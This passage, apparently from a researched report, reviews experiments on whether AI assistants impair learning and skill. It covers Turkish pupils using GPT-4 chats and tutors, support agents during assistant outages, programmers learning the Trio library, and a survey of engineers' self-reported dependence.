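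None of the experiments discussed here varied how engaging or personalised a working medical, legal or therapeutic assistant was and then counted the wrong answers its users accepted. As in other trials with real patients, researchers would have to study errors that the assistant makes anyway. For example, after each of the 13 corrections to Therabot, staff could have asked the user whether they had already believed the reply or acted on it. With enough such cases from larger trials, researchers could check whether users with the strongest bond to the program were also the most likely to report having done so.

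## What happens when the assistant is taken away

The experiments with planted errors and agreeable chatbots tested people while they had the assistant. Someone who never accepts a wrong answer from an assistant may still be unable to do the work without it, and three studies measured what people could do once it was gone. School pupils who had used an ordinary chatbot did worse than classmates who had never had one, and programmers who had learned a new tool with an assistant did worse than those who had learned it without one. Customer-support staff, however, seem to have kept some of what their assistant had shown them.

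### Mathematics pupils in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the pupils practised on set problems and sat a closed-book exam whose problems closely matched the practice ones.

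Only the practice period differed between classes. Some classes had their notes and textbook, some also had a plain chat with OpenAI's GPT-4, and some had a tutor the researchers built on the same model. Practice and exam marks both counted towards pupils' grades, so pupils had a reason to get the practice answers right by any means available.

The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* gives the results as shares of the available marks. The table adds the paper's adjusted differences to the textbook group's average.

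| | Textbook and notes | Plain GPT-4 chat | GPT-4 tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4% | 42.1% | 64.5% |
| Exam, without help | 32.1% | 26.7% | 31.7% |

In practice, the plain-chat group scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and the tutor group scored 127% higher. On the exam, the plain-chat group scored 17% lower than the textbook group. Average exam scores were low, so this was a loss of 5.4 marks out of 100, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 10. The tutor group did about as well on the exam as the textbook group, so the tutor prevented the harm but did not measurably improve what pupils could do alone.

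Both chatbots ran on GPT-4 and differed only in their system prompts. The plain chat's prompt contained the problem and directions to help the pupil solve it and to follow the pupil's instructions carefully. The tutor's prompt added rules to ask to see the pupil's work, give as little information as possible at first, and never give the full solution, even if the pupil asked the model to play a role. It also added material from the school's teachers on each problem, including its solution, common mistakes and how to respond to them.

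One problem asked for the line through the point (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The tutor's prompt included the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps to reach it. If the pupil hadn't started, the tutor was to ask what they knew about the slopes of parallel lines. If the pupil thought the slope was 2, the tutor was to warn them that the equation wasn't yet in the form that shows the slope. The tutor also had to tell pupils whether a proposed answer was correct. Pupils could therefore keep trying until they got it right, which probably explains part of the high practice scores.

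Pupils misjudged what they had learned. Those with the plain chat didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam, and those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better. Knowledge at Wharton reports that even high-achieving pupils were too optimistic. Bastani and colleagues didn't test why, but pupils may have judged their learning by how smoothly the practice had gone. Smooth practice is usually a reasonable sign of learning, but not when an assistant is supplying the answers.

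### Did the chat's mistakes do the damage?

GPT-4 was weak at maths by current standards. Bastani and colleagues asked the plain chat "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it was right 51% of the time. The pupils might therefore have done badly on the exam because they had learned wrong methods from it.

To check, the researchers compared results on problems where the chat was more and less reliable. Let $L$ be the share of its answers to a problem that contained an error of logic, and $A$ the share with an error of arithmetic. Their estimates imply that the plain-chat group's lead over the textbook group on a practice problem, in marks out of 100, was

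$$36.2 - 44.8\,L - 49.2\,A$$

Pupils with the chat scored 36 marks higher than pupils with only a textbook when the chat always got a problem right, and about 9 marks lower when it always made a logical error. This is over-reliance in the ordinary sense, because pupils handed in the chat's wrong answers and did worse than they would have without it. Arithmetic errors lowered their marks about as much as logical ones, although high-school pupils should be able to spot bad arithmetic. That suggests they were copying without reading, as does their most common request, which was for the answer.

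The matching estimate for the exam was

$$-3.5 - 2.9\,L - 9.9\,A$$

Here the effect of logical errors was small and could easily be due to chance. Pupils apparently learned a wrong method they had copied no better than a right one. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the chat did harm mainly because pupils used it as a "crutch" and so missed the practice.

The evidence for this is decent but not conclusive. The formula predicts an exam loss of 3.5 marks for a chat that never makes a mistake, but the margin of error includes zero. The error-free case matters now because GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would presumably solve nearly all of these school problems. Pupils who copied from it would accept far fewer errors, but the experiment can't establish how much less they would learn.

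### Support agents during outages

The second study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covered 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small American businesses by chat. Between autumn 2020 and early 2021, many of them got an assistant that suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. They had the assistant for months, and the interruptions to their access were accidental.

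The assistant's developers had fine-tuned GPT-3, an older model than the GPT-4 the pupils used, on the company's own conversations, labelled by whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. They gave extra weight to chats by the best agents, so an agent reading a suggestion was often in effect reading what a better colleague would have written.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent solved per hour by 15% on average, from 1.97 to about 2.27. The increase was 36% for the least skilled fifth of agents, with no significant change for the most skilled. Agents in their first month solved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year's experience solved no more than before. New agents with the assistant reached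 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

On average, agents followed 38% of the suggestions, by pasting them or typing something very similar. Those who followed more of them at the start gained more, close to 25% in the top fifth compared with 10% in the bottom fifth. Everyone followed more over time, including the best agents, whose solution rates and customer ratings fell slightly after they got the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some of them were relying on it too much, accepting an adequate suggestion instead of writing a better reply. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, also found signs that such tools can disrupt the work of top performers.

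These results don't show whether the agents had learned anything, because a new agent could have been twice as fast just by pasting the suggestions. Technical faults sometimes cut off the suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours, as on 10 September 2020, when an engineer's load test crashed the system. These outages help to show whether agents had learned, because agents who had only been pasting should have slowed to their old speed or below it.

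During outages, agents' chats with customers were 15% to 25% shorter than before they had the assistant. Agents in their first month with the assistant were little faster during an outage than they had been before, while those with three months' use were clearly faster. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the beginning, as one would expect if they had learned from trying the suggestions and seeing how customers reacted.

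Outages were rare, though, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe these estimates as noisy. Another reason for caution is that chat times fell by more during outages than the 10% to 15% they fell while the assistant was working. Either the chats during outages were different or the gap is due to chance, probably, since agents are unlikely to have worked better without the assistant. The researchers also had no record of whether each of these chats solved the customer's problem, so the outage results measure only speed. They are reasonable evidence against a collapse in skill, but weaker evidence that agents had become better at diagnosing faults.

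### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested a group between these two cases, working programmers who had to learn something unfamiliar. The research came from Anthropic, which makes Claude. The 52 participants wrote two short programs using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, which none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes, with instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

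The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin report a 17% difference, and Anthropic's summary gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without. The gap is probably nearer 15 percentage points, since 4.15 is about 15% of 27 and Anthropic's chart shows an average of about 65% without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a programmer most needs to check an assistant's work. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance, but everyone in it completed the second program, while four people in the other group ran out of time.

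Fixing errors seems to have helped participants learn. The median participant without AI encountered three errors while programming, compared with one in the AI group. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding how Trio works, so participants had to understand it to fix them. The assistant's code was generally right, so accepting it wasn't over-reliance on wrong answers. Participants who delegated everything got working programs but scored 39% on the quiz.

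From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How they used the assistant | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
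| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find or fix faults | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The first three groups averaged about 69% on the quiz, slightly above the people who had no AI, and the last three averaged about 33%. People could therefore use the assistant without learning less, and the seven who asked only about concepts were also quick. People who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored no higher than those who pasted it.

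Each group had only two to seven people, so the exact scores mean little. Participants also chose how to work, and a programmer who already understands the basics can more easily ask a good conceptual question. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison doesn't show that these habits caused the difference. Only the overall comparison between participants with and without AI was randomized.

Participants took the quiz minutes after a programming exercise that lasted at most 35 minutes and used a library they had no need to learn for their jobs. They were paid a flat $150 and told to work as fast as they could, which encouraged delegation. Anthropic calls them mostly junior, although more than half reported at least seven years of coding. The study also doesn't compare the assistant with a helpful colleague, who might also have prevented the errors that people learn from. The pilot studies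 produced an unplanned finding about dependence. In the first, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter instructions.

### Answers, hints and practice

The support agents seem to have learned from a tool that wrote complete replies, so the Turkish results can't be explained entirely by answers harming learning and hints protecting it.

Other education research also conflicts with it. A Stanford review published in November 2026 by Walker, Fesler and colleagues found strong causal evidence in only 52 of 1,686 collected papers on AI in education. In one of the 52, US college students who immediately got the answer and an explanation did better on a later test than students whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. In another, German pupils learned about as much from an ordinary chatbot as from one with added study prompts.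 Walker and colleagues point out that teachers supplied the Turkish tutor's guidance, while other tools generated their own. A hint may help only if it addresses the mistake the pupil is making.

How people use an assistant's answers probably matters more than whether they get them. In Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI scored higher on a test taken without it, and part of the gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them. Like the programmers, these students chose how to use the AI, so the way they used it may not explain the difference.

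A study of an online mathematics platform, which Walker and colleagues also describe, partly avoids this difficulty by comparing two kinds of problem instead of good and bad users. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on text practice problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, than on problems with graphs. They then did worse on text problems in supervised tests, relative to graph problems. Something else may have changed at the same time, but the pattern is hard to explain without some loss of practice.

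The support agents also got frequent feedback on whether an answer worked. If an agent pastes a reply and the customer still can't log in, she finds out within a minute or two, and she'll see a similar problem again soon, since two topics made up half of all the conversations. A pupil who copied an answer from the plain chat got no such feedback. Programmers do get feedback when they run their code, but the assistant's code usually worked the first time, so its users saw few of the error messages that taught those working without it.

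Requiring people to show they can do the work may have a similar effect. Another study Walker and colleagues reviewed tested the addition of an AI tutor to a mathematics platform for American middle schools. The tutor produced a significant gain on the practised material only when pupils had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Even then, a later test showed no significant improvement overall.

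The two groups without the assistant also learned in different ways. The Turkish pupils without AI spent the practice period solving problems, which is a good way to learn mathematics. The support agents without it had a short weekly session with a manager, who often told them only that their figures were too low. An assistant that shows a novice how the best agents reply could easily improve on that. Finishing sooner also helped the agents do their job, whether or not they learned, whereas a pupil's practice answers were useful only for learning and the grade.

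Doctors and lawyers can be in either position. An experienced cardiologist loses little by looking up a familiar dose with an assistant. Newly qualified physicians, who account for a larger share of OpenEvidence use than of the workforce, are still developing the judgment they need to check its answers. Patients also give much slower feedback than customers in a chat. A warning light like the one in Lahore may stop a junior doctor from accepting a wrong diagnosis, but she still misses the practice of making the diagnosis herself.

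Newer models may make better tutors. In the British classroom trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors checked each message from Google's LearnLM before pupils saw it and approved the vast majority unedited. But the trial didn't measure longer-term learning. Walker and colleagues found some gains that lasted three days to a week, but no evidence yet on whether any last much longer. The pupils and programmers who failed to learn something new weren't tested for the loss of a skill they already had, which would presumably take longer still to appear.

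### What engineers report about their own dependence

Asking people whether they have become dependent is much easier than taking the assistant away to find out. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of 119 software practitioners in several countries. Most described what the paper calls functional dependence, meaning language models had become part of their routine because they saved time. A few reported trouble limiting their use or an emotional attachment to the tool.

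The survey also found "patterns consistent with overreliance", mainly engineers who asked a model before checking the documentation or asking a colleague. But these engineers said they still checked the output. The researchers define over-reliance as trusting a system too much and skipping such checks, so asking a model first isn't an example of it, and may be appropriate if the engineer then tests the code.

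The survey can't show what share of engineers are dependent, because the researchers wanted to describe the range of experiences and didn't try to estimate how common each one is. A more serious problem is that engineers can't report a loss of skill they haven't noticed. The Turkish pupils gave their opinions just after sitting an exam and still didn't realise that the plain chat had set them back. Shen and Tamkin's programmers were more perceptive, as those with AI rated their own learning lower, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

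The engineers' assurance that they check the output is the hardest part of the survey to interpret. Shen and Tamkin found the largest loss on questions that test whether someone can find a fault in code. An engineer with that weakness could read every line the assistant wrote, report truthfully that she had checked it, and still miss a fault.
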